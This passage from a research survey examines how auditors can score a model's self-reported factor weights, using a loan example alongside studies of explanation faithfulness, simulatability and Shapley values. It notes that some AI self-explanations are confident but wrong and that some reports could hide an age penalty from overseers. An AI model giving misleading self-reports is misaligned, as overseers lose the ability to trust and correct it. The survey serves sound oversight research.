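| Halved | 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Omitting | 4.9% | .60 | 0% | 50% |
| Sign-flipped | 9.9% | .20 | 0% | 100% |
| Noisy | 11.5% | .07 | 10.3% | 0% |
| Common-sense guess | 12.3% | 0 | 11.4% | 50% |
| Shifted | 18.8% | -.52 | 16.0% | 100% |

As with cosine similarity, rescaling the weights doesn't change the test result but shifting them does, so the halved report is perfect and the shifted report does worse than the guess. Reversing the sign of age's weight leads to exactly twice as many wrong predictions as leaving age out.

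In a real audit, the accuracy of predictions from the revealed weights indicates how well a set of weights could be expected to predict. Freedman and Toni's regressions predicted 80.4% of held-out choices. If common sense had predicted 65% and a model's reported weights 75%, the report would have provided 10 of the 15.4 points that the regressions added, or about 65% of the gain. A report could also beat the regression, for example if the auditor had few choices from which to estimate the revealed weights. The report's disagreement with those weights would then raise its score on this test, though it would lower its correlation with them.

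### Explanations of unusual behaviour

Records with a dozen listed factors are a favourable setting for explanations. Karvonen and colleagues tried the idea on odd responses to ordinary prompts, most of them from real users. An AI investigator looked for unexpected responses, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

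Observers predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by at most 15. The researchers compared predictions made from the conversation alone with predictions that also used the model's explanation. Ordinary explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

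Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two models on 21,780 and 33,922 of the investigator's explanations. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The researchers attribute this to the explanations being confident and specific but often wrong, and to strong observers already predicting well from the conversation alone. A separate test with planted opinions supports their account. The trained 8B model cited the user's opinion as a factor in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the answer, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

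Direct questions worked better. When the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behaviour, both became about as accurate on new investigations as Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for reported weights, because asking for a weight also means asking about a particular factor. Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A loan model that reads a form is closer to the first setting, while one that reads letters and emails is closer to the second.

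### What observers do with an explanation

The observers in these two studies were language models, and people may react differently. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some volunteers predicted correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. An explanation that makes an overseer much more confident but no more accurate may be worse than no explanation.

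The form of the explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared models' own accounts with measured influences, known as feature attributions. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers altered parts of each passage to find which had most influenced the answer, then described the result in words. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the lowest and highest gains among the three models, in percentage points of exactly correct predictions.

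| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word or phrase | -1.1 to 0.6 |
| Model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The attributions came from experiments on the model, but naming the most influential word barely helped the observer. Accurate information doesn't help an observer who can't apply it to the next case. The reasoning helped most, but partly because it contained facts about the passage that were useful for the second question. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions about Llama and an average of 18.2 to predictions about the other models. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that Qwen 3 models' short explanations helped observers more than their reasoning, which was over five times as long.

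An observer can also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how text classifiers would label film reviews, short biographies and other texts. The classifiers were right on half of the test texts and wrong on the rest, so always predicting the correct label would score 50%. Given only the task description and label names, the observers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they predicted at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes. Explanations added little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation linked "dentist" to teeth and dentistry, while another used words such as "scholarship" and "professor". Both led to the same average score of .712.

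Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Class_0" was meant to make the observers rely on the explanations, but it created another shortcut. An explanation that only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

These were explanations of separate classifiers rather than self-reports, and they helped more on harder tasks. The problem could still arise with a loan model. An observer asked which applicant the model will approve may instead pick the one who seems to deserve the loan. If the observer ignores a good report, the measured gain will be too low. If the report contains general advice about lending that helps the observer judge the applicants, the gain will overstate the model's self-knowledge. An explanation by another model is a useful check for this overstatement.

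Poché and colleagues recommend using several observers and including more of the cases in which the model makes mistakes, since observers can't identify those by solving the task themselves. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts remind the observer that the model is sometimes wrong. Such instructions may not be enough, because Poché and colleagues found that telling observers to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Hase and Potts also use this kind of test to train models, so a model might change its behaviour to fit its explanations.

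### Choosing the test inputs

A predictive score can miss the errors that an overseer most wants to find. In the loan example, the sign-flipped and omitting reports both predict every choice correctly if age never varies, and errors about a factor that varies only occasionally are almost as easy to miss. The income dataset used by Mayne and colleagues has 11 factors. If paired records differ in at most two of them, each factor differs in at most 18% of pairs on average. If age differed in 18% of pairs and changed the model's answer in one in eight of those, it would matter in only 2.3% of the tests. Leaving age out of the report would then lower the normalised gain by at most 0.08 for an observer who is right 72% of the time without an explanation.

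An accurate report can also receive no credit if it only confirms what the observer already assumed. For example, a report that income helps and debt hurts won't change the predictions of an observer who expected this. Nor will a truthful report that a lender ignores age, if the observer had assumed so, though an overseer would still value the confirmation. One remedy is to ask the observer for probabilities and score them with the Brier score. If the report raises the observer's confidence that age won't change the decision from 80% to 95%, and age indeed makes no difference, the penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.0025, even though the prediction is the same.

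Rare factors need a different remedy. Chen and colleagues say that a model's users and developers should decide which inputs they care about. Someone checking for age discrimination could use pairs of applications that are close to the borderline for approval and differ only in age, with one applicant under 62 and the other over, and report the result separately from the overall gain. The sign-flipped report would fail this test every time. The test should also include changes that don't affect the decision, so that a model can't do well by claiming that everything matters.

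The choice of inputs can greatly change the result. When Mayne and colleagues applied their measure to questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each model on the main datasets. But explanations aren't always worse when sensitive factors are involved. On the income data, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not.

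Choosing inputs in this way still depends on someone suspecting the right factor. An open-ended search can find factors nobody suspected, and Karvonen and colleagues estimate that theirs cost roughly $1 to $2 per behaviour investigated. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

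## Whether the measures disagree on the same reports

Each view has its own score, so a report can do well on one and badly on another. The table gives five scores for each of the four loan reports. Rank correlation applies Pearson's formula to the factors' ranks, with the highest weight ranked first. In the last column, a reported weight of 0 counts as a wrong sign.

| Report | r | Rank correlation | Concordance | Mean squared error | Correct signs |
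|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1 | 1 | .79 | 840 | 5 of 5 |
| Sign-flipped | .96 | 1 | .95 | 320 | 4 of 5 |
| Omitting | .99 | 1 | .99 | 80 | 4 of 5 |
| Noisy | .95 | .90 | .93 | 420 | 5 of 5 |

We can use the noisy report to show how the calculation works. The revealed weights average 16 and the reported weights average 6, so we first subtract each average from its own set of weights.

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Job tenure | Age | Total |
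|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed weight - 16 | +74 | -86 | +34 | +14 | -36 | 0 |
| Reported weight - 6 | +54 | -76 | +64 | +4 | -46 | 0 |
| Product of the two | 3,996 | 6,536 | 2,176 | 56 | 1,656 | 14,420 |
| Squared error of the report | 900 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 2,100 |

The squares in the first row add up to 15,520 and those in the second to 14,920, so

r = 14,420 / √(15,520 × 14,920) = .95

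Dividing the same totals by five gives a covariance of 2,884 and variances of 3,104 and 2,984. The averages differ by 10, so

concordance = 2 × 2,884 / (3,104 + 2,984 + 10²) = .93

The mean squared error is 2,100 / 5 = 420. The noisy report ranks savings above income but otherwise has the order right, so its rank correlation is .90.

### Which reports come out ahead

The sign-flipped report scores better than the noisy one on correlation, rank correlation, concordance and squared error. It also scores better on the test of predicting the model's choices, as long as all five factors vary. Replacing correlation with squared error therefore doesn't help catch a reversed age weight. On both squared error and concordance, the two reports that would hide the age penalty from an overseer score best, and the two that would reveal it score worst.

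Age has a small weight, so reversing it produces an error of only 40 points on one factor, which adds 1,600 to the total squared error. The noisy report misses income by 30 points and three other factors by 20 points each, for a total squared error of 2,100.

Giving age extra weight in the score solves part of the problem. Counting its squared error one and a half times is enough to rank the sign-flipped report below the noisy one. When age has ten times the weight of each other factor, the average errors are 1,143 for the sign-flipped report, 407 for the noisy report, 364 for the halved report and 286 for the omitting report.

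The omitting report still comes first, although an overseer reading it would conclude that age made no difference. It gives age a weight of 0 where the revealed weight is -20, and the noisy report gives -40, so both miss by 20 points. Weighting age more heavily in the score cannot put the noisy report ahead, because the two reports have the same error on age and the noisy report has other errors too. An auditor who wants to distinguish an omission from an overstatement needs either a penalty that treats them differently, which has the drawbacks described under the error view, or a separate check on age.

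For that check, the auditor has to record which factor the report got wrong and whether it reversed that factor or left it out. Counting correct signs isn't enough, because a report that reversed income would also get four of five right.

### Renaming a factor changes the correlation

The direction in which we name a factor is often arbitrary. Instead of debt, the auditor could ask about freedom from debt, and instead of age, about youth. The weights for these two factors would then change from -70 and -20 to +70 and +20. If the auditor reverses the reported weights as well, nothing about the model or the accuracy of its reports has changed. The scores for the four reports are now as follows:

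| Report | r, old names | r, new names | Concordance, old names | Concordance, new names | Mean squared error, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1 | 1 | .79 | .44 | 840 |
| Sign-flipped | .96 | .94 | .95 | .85 | 320 |
| Omitting | .99 | .98 | .99 | .95 | 80 |
| Noisy | .95 | .65 | .93 | .64 | 420 |

The noisy report's correlation falls from .95 to .65. With the old names, the two weights furthest apart were income at +90 and debt at -70, and a report could get a high correlation largely by having those two at opposite ends. With the new names, every revealed weight is positive and the average rises from 16 to 52. Correlation now depends on differences in size between the weights, which the noisy report gets badly wrong. Squared error doesn't change, because reversing the signs of both the reported and the revealed weight leaves the distance between them the same.

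Each of the five factors can be named in either direction, which gives 32 combinations. Across these, the noisy report's correlation ranges from .65 to .99, while the sign-flipped report's stays between .94 and .96. If the auditor asks about a lack of savings instead of savings and keeps the other original names, the noisy report's correlation rises to .99 and overtakes the sign-flipped report's.

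Psychologists met this problem when they compared people's scores on sets of personality or ability scales. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, calls it a clear weakness of correlation, since the direction of a psychological scale is often arbitrary. Jacob Cohen had proposed in 1969 measuring each score from the scale's neutral point instead of from the person's average. R Documentation's *Matrix and profile congruences and distances* reproduces his example, in which Ira and Jim have scores on five items with a neutral point of 3.5. Their scores correlate at .67. Reversing one item changes the correlation to -.37, but Cohen's measure stays at .49.

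On a scale from -100 to 100 the neutral point is 0, so Cohen's measure is the same as the cosine similarity suggested earlier. The halved report scores 1, the omitting report .99, the sign-flipped report .95 and the noisy report .94. These scores stay the same however the factors are named, which is another reason to prefer Cohen's measure to correlation, although it still ranks the noisy report last.

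Naming matters less in the experiments with instilled weights, because the random preferences of the 100 characters point in both directions and the effects of naming largely average out. An auditor with a single loan model can't average them out this way.

Squared error still depends on how the input is divided into factors. Zhang and colleagues merged the five factors in their questions about social bias into three broader groups, then into two. They counted a group as influential if any of its factors was, and gave it the highest importance the model had reported for any of them. The average Counterfactual Brier Score rose from 0.709 with five factors to 0.719 with three groups and 0.794 with two. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, rose from 0.522 to 0.780. The models' answers and reports were the same throughout, so scores from audits that divide the input differently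 aren't comparable.

### Different verdicts on the same explanations

The loan reports are invented, and the measures might rarely disagree on real ones. Published comparisons suggest that disagreement is common, though most of them concern explanations in prose. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared three ways of deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledged a planted hint. On the same data, two methods gave the rates of 69.7% and 82.6% already mentioned, and the third gave 74.4%. The models' ranking also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the method that combined keywords with a panel of models but seventh when a single model judged every response, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The methods differ in strictness, since it is easier for a response to mention a hint than to show that the answer depended on it.

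The number of explanations an auditor collects can matter as much. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also counts a hint as acknowledged if any of several sampled explanations mentions it. With 16 samples and a hint attributed to a professor, the rate for Gemma-3-4B approached 90%, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Gemma if one read a single explanation and the other read 16.

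Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared two measures that label each explanation faithful or unfaithful. One averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions generated from it
- whether the model changes its answer after reading a version rewritten to support another option
- whether the model notices that information is missing after the researchers delete the words it called important

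The other measure edits the explanation as little as possible to make it support another option, and labels the original explanation faithful if the model then switches to that option. On 310 commonsense questions from the ECQA dataset, the two measures gave opposite labels to 48.3% of explanations, averaged over four models. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. Across six datasets, the rate was 50.4%, about what we would expect if one of the measures assigned its two labels at random with equal probability.

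Some of that disagreement comes from the cut-off. The three-part measure produces a score between 0 and 1, and Dhaini and colleagues labelled an explanation faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset and model. On GSM8K, a set of 250 maths problems, an average of 119 explanations were faithful by this measure alone, and only 10 were faithful by the other alone. The three-part measure must therefore have labelled almost half of the explanations faithful instead of the intended quarter, presumably because many scores were tied at the cut-off. A different cut-off could have given quite a different rate of disagreement.

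Dhaini and colleagues also say that the direction of disagreement is consistent across models within each dataset, which would suggest that the measures capture different properties of the task. In their figures, however, the direction is consistent for only three of the six datasets. On a set of logic problems, for example, the three-part measure rated 130 of Llama-3.3-70B's explanations more favorably than the other measure did, and 19 less favorably. For GPT-4o-mini, it rated 28 more favorably and 90 less favorably.

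We would also need to know how often each measure gives different results for the same explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that language models can respond differently to the same input, and that removing a comma can change a prediction. They conclude that a single run isn't definitive evidence of faithfulness. Repeating both tests on the same explanations would show how much of the 48.3% is random variation.

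Even a reliable disagreement between the measures wouldn't show which one was right, and here both could be wrong. They mostly test whether an explanation makes sense and whether the model follows the explanation when reading it back, so a persuasive but false account of the original decision could pass. The comparison is good evidence that the label "faithful" depends on the test, but weak evidence about errors in numerical weights.

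### Sensitivity to known distortions

A comparison is more informative when the researchers know what is wrong with a report. Zhang and colleagues told models to rate every factor between 0.85 and 0.95, or every factor between 0.05 and 0.15, whatever its real importance. They also compared how sensitive six scores are to inflated and deflated reports:

| Score | Inflated | Deflated |
|---|---|---|
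| Counterfactual Brier Score | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Spherical score | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Correlation measure from *Walk the Talk?* | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Self-reported score | 0 | 1 |

The first three are proper scores. By these figures, the Brier version is the most sensitive of the three and the least balanced, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the most balanced. The correlation measure does worse than the Brier version on both tests, as expected, because it is unaffected by a shift common to all the numbers. F1 falls sharply for deflated reports, which have no recall, and much less for inflated ones, which lose only precision.

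This is direct evidence against relying on correlation to detect exaggeration. However, it concerns distortions that affect every factor at once. A report that is accurate except on age would be a different test, and the loan example suggests that the Brier version would do poorly on it.

Zhang and colleagues also publish four reports factor by factor, so we can score them in other ways. The table counts a factor as named if the model rated it at least 0.5.

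| Question | Counterfactual Brier Score | r | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two airport passengers had drugs? | 0.99 | .99 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of two job candidates is good at maths? | 0.14 | -.97 | 0 | 0 |
| What was the population of a city near Memphis? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How many copies of a Roald Dahl story sold? | 0.10 | undefined | 1 | .10 |

In the second case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the candidates' identity and qualifications an importance of 0, although changing either one changed its answer. That report scores badly on every measure, while the first and third score well on all of them. The measures disagree on the Roald Dahl question, discussed earlier, where altering any of ten paragraphs changed the answer but the model named only one. Precision is perfect because the paragraph it named did affect the answer. Correlation is undefined because all ten measured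 effects are equal. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the measures agree, but they suggest that the choice of measure matters least for reports that are almost entirely right or wrong.

### Whether improving one measure improves the others

If several measures capture the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one measure and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. In some runs, they also contrasted it with the lowest-scoring one. They then scored the trained model with the other measures.

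Four of the measures alter the chain of thought and record how the model's probability for its original answer changes. One cuts the reasoning short, one inserts a mistake, one replaces the text with filler and one paraphrases it. The first three changes should affect the answer if the model uses its reasoning, while a paraphrase should not. Training on one of these measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on a set of science questions and in 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. If the measures were unrelated and training had no general effect, we would expect about 36 on each set.

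The measures overlap only partly. Sun and colleagues suggest that some may even conflict, because training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. That is weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least 8 times in 12 about 19% of the time. Their later experiment, which merged pairs of trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, provides stronger evidence. All six merged models did better than the original on the three measures that reward sensitivity and worse on paraphrasing. A model that reacts more to any change in its reasoning may also react to changes that shouldn't matter.

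Measures that work differently sometimes agreed better. One measure makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step in its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. Training on this measure improved the others in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. But measures can improve together because they share a flaw, or because training makes the answers more consistent in general. Sun and colleagues say that no gold standard for faithfulness exists and that they don't claim to verify any of the measures.

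To find out which measure is right, researchers need cases where they have other grounds for knowing which report is better. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked its proposed measures against an external criterion. One of them recorded how far a model's answers shifted when researchers removed its chain of thought. The shift should be larger for a model that relies on its reasoning, but it was clearly smaller for the more faithful of the two models. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained on known preferences allow a similar check for numerical weights. An auditor could take these models' most accurate reports, reverse or delete one weight at a time, and see which scores get worse and by how much.

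## What the true weight of a factor is

Researchers who deliberately give a model specific preferences know which weights its reports should match. An auditor of an ordinary loan model has to measure the weights. Different experiments give different numbers for the same factor, so a report can match the weight measured in one experiment and contradict the weight measured in another.

### Five measurements of one decision

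In the borderline decision where applicant A's income is higher than B's by a tenth of the range and A is older by half the range, the loan model picks A 47.5% of the time. The table gives five references for the influence of age.

| Reference | Question it answers | Result for age |
|---|---|---|
| Regression weight | How heavily does age count across many decisions? | -20 |
| Single-factor removal | Would the likelier pick change if the ages were equal? | Yes |
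| Flip rate | How often would the likelier pick change if the age gap took other values? | 72.5% |
| Change in probability | How much does the age gap change A's chance of approval? | -23.6 points |
| Shapley value | What is age's share of the difference between A's chance and an even chance? | -23.3 points |

The flip rate depends on which replacements the auditor tries. The figure in the table comes from replacing the age gap with values spread evenly from -1 to 1. The model leans towards A whenever the gap is below 0.45, as it is for 72.5% of those values. With replacements spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the flip rate would be only 25%.

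The flip rate also depends on whether the model always gives its more likely answer. If it answers at random in proportion to its probabilities, two runs of the unaltered decision would disagree 49.9% of the time. Making the ages equal would raise that to only 51.1%, so the flip rate would barely reflect an effect of almost 24 points. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by running their models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words.

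To calculate a Shapley value, the auditor starts with two identical applicants and adds the real differences between them one at a time, in every possible order. Adding the age gap first lowers A's chance from 50% to 26.9%. Adding it after the income gap lowers A's chance from 71.1% to 47.5%. The age gap's Shapley value is the average fall, 23.3 percentage points. Unlike removal effects, Shapley values always add up to the combined effect of all the differences.

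For this model, the references differ less than they appear to in the table. In log-odds, the age gap subtracts 1.0 whether or not there is an income gap, so the removal effect and the Shapley value are both -1.0. Multiplying the regression's age multiplier of -2 by the age gap of 0.5 also gives -1.0. When a model only adds up its factors, an auditor can convert any of these three numbers into the others.

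### Factors that work together or replace each other

The conversion fails when the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose one lender approves only applicants who have both a high income and low debt, and another approves anyone who has either. An applicant with a high income and low debt gets a loan from both lenders. The table shows what happens when the auditor changes the high income to a low income, the low debt to high debt, or both. A 1 means the approval becomes a refusal.

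| Rule | Change income | Change debt | Change both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

If the lender requires both factors, each has an effect of 1, although their combined effect is only 1. A report that gives both factors full importance gets a perfect Counterfactual Brier Score, but each factor's Shapley value is 0.5, so by that measure the report is wrong by 0.5 on each.

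If either of two factors is enough to produce a decision, changing only one has no effect. A model that truthfully reports relying on both gets the worst possible Counterfactual Brier Score, and an auditor who measures precision would count both factors as invented. A report that neither factor mattered would get a perfect score. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same objection to removing one part of a model at a time. If two parts play the same critical role and the model needs only one, each appears to contribute nothing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which every AI agent in a team has a clone and removing any single agent changes nothing.

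Shapley values give credit to both factors, but the values are the same under the two rules, so an overseer can't use them to tell which rule the lender follows. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this limitation for two AI models that can fully replace each other. Each model gets a Shapley value of one half, although removing either one alone would make no difference.

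The distinction matters when an auditor checks whether a lender uses age. Suppose the lender approves anyone who is young or has a high income. Changing a young applicant's age has no effect if their income is high, but turns an approval into a refusal if their income is low. An auditor who tests only high-income applicants would wrongly clear the lender. Testing more varied applicants or changing two factors at once would reveal the problem. Five factors form only ten pairs, while exact Shapley values require all 32 combinations. For the ten paragraphs in a HotpotQA question, they require 1,024. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their single-factor tests miss interactions, but reject the full Shapley calculation because it requires too much computation.

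The same difficulty arises with reports that only name factors. Shanklin and colleagues compare two common measures of such reports. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the auditor removes the named factors, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when the auditor keeps only the named factors, and should be small. If the lender requires both a high income and low debt, a report that names only income gets the best possible result on comprehensiveness and the worst on sufficiency. If either is enough, the results are reversed. Only a report that names both factors does well on both measures under either rule.

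Lenders may already be using Shapley values for legal notices. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing the principal reasons for a refusal. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed it, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their log-odds of default among groups of factors, and names the groups with the largest shares. The choice of profile can hide a factor completely. If a 70-year-old applicant is compared with a reference applicant who is also 70, age gets a share of zero, however heavily the model penalises it.

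A more basic objection to Shapley values is that they can give an irrelevant feature a larger value than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen with four or more yes-or-no features. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. The proof uses specially constructed functions, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with loans. But an auditor can't treat the largest Shapley value as proof that a factor was decisive.

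### What correlated factors do to regression weights

Regression weights have a different weakness, which affects even models that simply add up their factors. Suppose income and savings always differ by the same amount in the applications the auditor uses. Then only the sum of their weights, 140, affects the choices. Weights of +90 and +50 fit the data exactly as well as +70 and +70, or +140 and 0, so the regression can't show whether a report of +90 and +50 is right.

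When factors are imperfectly correlated, their weights can still be estimated, but less precisely. With two factors whose correlation is ρ, the standard error of each weight is about 1/√(1 - ρ²) times what it would be if the factors were uncorrelated. At a correlation of .9, the standard errors are about 2.3 times as large.

Leaving out a correlated factor can be worse, because it can reverse a sign. Suppose older applicants tend to have more savings, with a correlation of .6, and the auditor forgets to include savings in the regression. If age and savings vary equally and the other factors are unrelated to them, the regression credits age with part of the effect of savings:

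estimated age weight ≈ -20 + 0.6 × 50 = +10

The lender penalises age, but in the regression it appears to favour older applicants. A truthful report of -20 would then count as a sign error.

According to *MinShap* (2026), Shapley values are stable when factors are correlated but don't directly identify redundant factors. Methods that measure what a factor adds once all the others are known do identify redundancy, but can be unstable.

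An auditor who writes the test applications can avoid correlated factors by choosing each value independently, as Atkinson and colleagues did in their experiments with instilled preferences. But this will produce some implausible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model may treat them differently from real ones.

### Lessons from feature attribution

Researchers faced these problems earlier with feature attributions, which give each part of an input, such as a pixel, a share of the credit for the output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced an earlier correlation measure with a squared error that they call infidelity. If I is a random change to the input x, φ the attribution and f the model, then

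infidelity = E[(Σ Iᵢφᵢ - (f(x) - f(x - I)))²]

A squared-error score compares the change in output that an attribution predicts, as a sum over features, with the change that actually occurs. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best attribution under this score depends on which changes the evaluator makes. If the evaluator makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the slope of the model's output. If they remove whole features one at a time, it is the effect of each removal. If they remove several features together, with suitable probabilities, it is the Shapley value. The score therefore can't settle what the true weight is, because the best-scoring attribution is whatever quantity the chosen experiment measures.

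The replacement value matters even for a model that just adds up weighted inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing features of such a model with zero favours attributions equal to the weight times the feature's value, while adding random noise favours the weight alone. For age in the borderline loan decision, the first would be -1.0 and the second -2. Both are correct, but they measure different things. In the paper's tests of more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, the ranking of the methods also changed with the replacement.

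### Inputs that the model would never see

Removing information from an input can also lower a model's accuracy by making the input unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed this with image classifiers. One model's accuracy fell from 76.7% on normal images to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New models trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the information had survived, and the original model's accuracy dropped mainly because the images were unfamiliar to it.

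In a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", the researcher takes the training and test images, removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, and trains a new model from scratch. If the pixels were important, accuracy should fall sharply. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

Retraining solves one problem, but the evaluator is then no longer testing the original model. Someone auditing a lender needs to know how the deployed model uses age, not what a new model could learn without it. ROAR can also miss redundancy, since accuracy may not fall until the researcher removes every feature that carries the same information.

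Even a good ROAR score may reveal little about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps with two simple filters. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet one filter improved the scores in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. The likely reason is that blurrier maps lead ROAR to remove solid blocks, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after a random half of the pixels was erased, but 28% after a random rectangle of the same area was erased.

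Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models may also refuse to respond to unnatural text, or keep predicting a text's sentiment after a researcher has deleted every word that expressed it. If an auditor blanks out an applicant's age, a loan model might infer it from the employment history or count the missing field against the applicant. Replacing the age with another plausible one is a cleaner test of the age's weight.

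More recent work hasn't found a universal solution. Picard and colleagues report that the replacements in common use either leave information behind or produce unnatural images. They propose a replacement designed for each model, which improves this trade-off. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts its scores for how much information each test removes, because otherwise a method can score lower just for having a different pattern of removal. Shanklin and colleagues argue that many disagreements between measures aren't errors in measuring one quantity, because an attribution doesn't specify what it claims. Its users have to decide which comparisons would make it true or false, based on what they need it for.

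### How much the Counterfactual Brier Score depends on the test

Zhang and colleagues had another language model alter each factor in two other ways, by making a minimal edit and by substituting text with a different meaning. The average Counterfactual Brier Score changed little, but the flip rates of individual factors changed noticeably. This is reassuring for someone comparing models, but an overseer interested only in age should check that its measured effect stays similar when the wording changes.

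The score also rose when Zhang and colleagues merged the factors into larger groups. Merging can help with redundancy, since replacing income and debt together would reveal that a lender accepts either. But they combined their single-factor results instead of replacing whole groups, so two factors that could substitute for each other would still appear to have no influence. To detect such pairs, an auditor has to rerun the model with the whole group replaced.

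### Tests that need no true weight

An auditor can test a report without first deciding what the correct weights are. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's parameters with random ones and checked whether its attributions changed. For example, if a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an explanation based on w₁ and w₂ must change when they do. In another test, they retrained the model on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the attributions from two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were independent of the model's parameters and training data.

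The results of such tests depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the test.

The equivalent test for self-reports is to change a model's preferences and ask again. A report that stays the same can't be describing the preferences, but one that changes may still be wrong, so the test can only rule reports out. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment included a version of this test, and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights the fine-tuned models gave to factors.

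*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with its stated weights. The researchers ask the model for a probability, such as the chance that a film review is positive, and for its reasons, each with an importance weight. Repeating the question ten times gives 50 reasons, which the model merges into five, partly because overlapping reasons would make a regression unstable. The researchers then change the five weights by random percentages, send the altered weights back with the same review and ask for a new probability. A linear regression of the probabilities on the altered weights shows which stated reasons the model responds to.

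They tested four models on film reviews, prompts that may or may not be harmful, and hateful texts. The regressions explained between 16% and 42% of the variation in the probabilities. The fit was worse when a model was almost certain of its answer, because its probability then barely changed.

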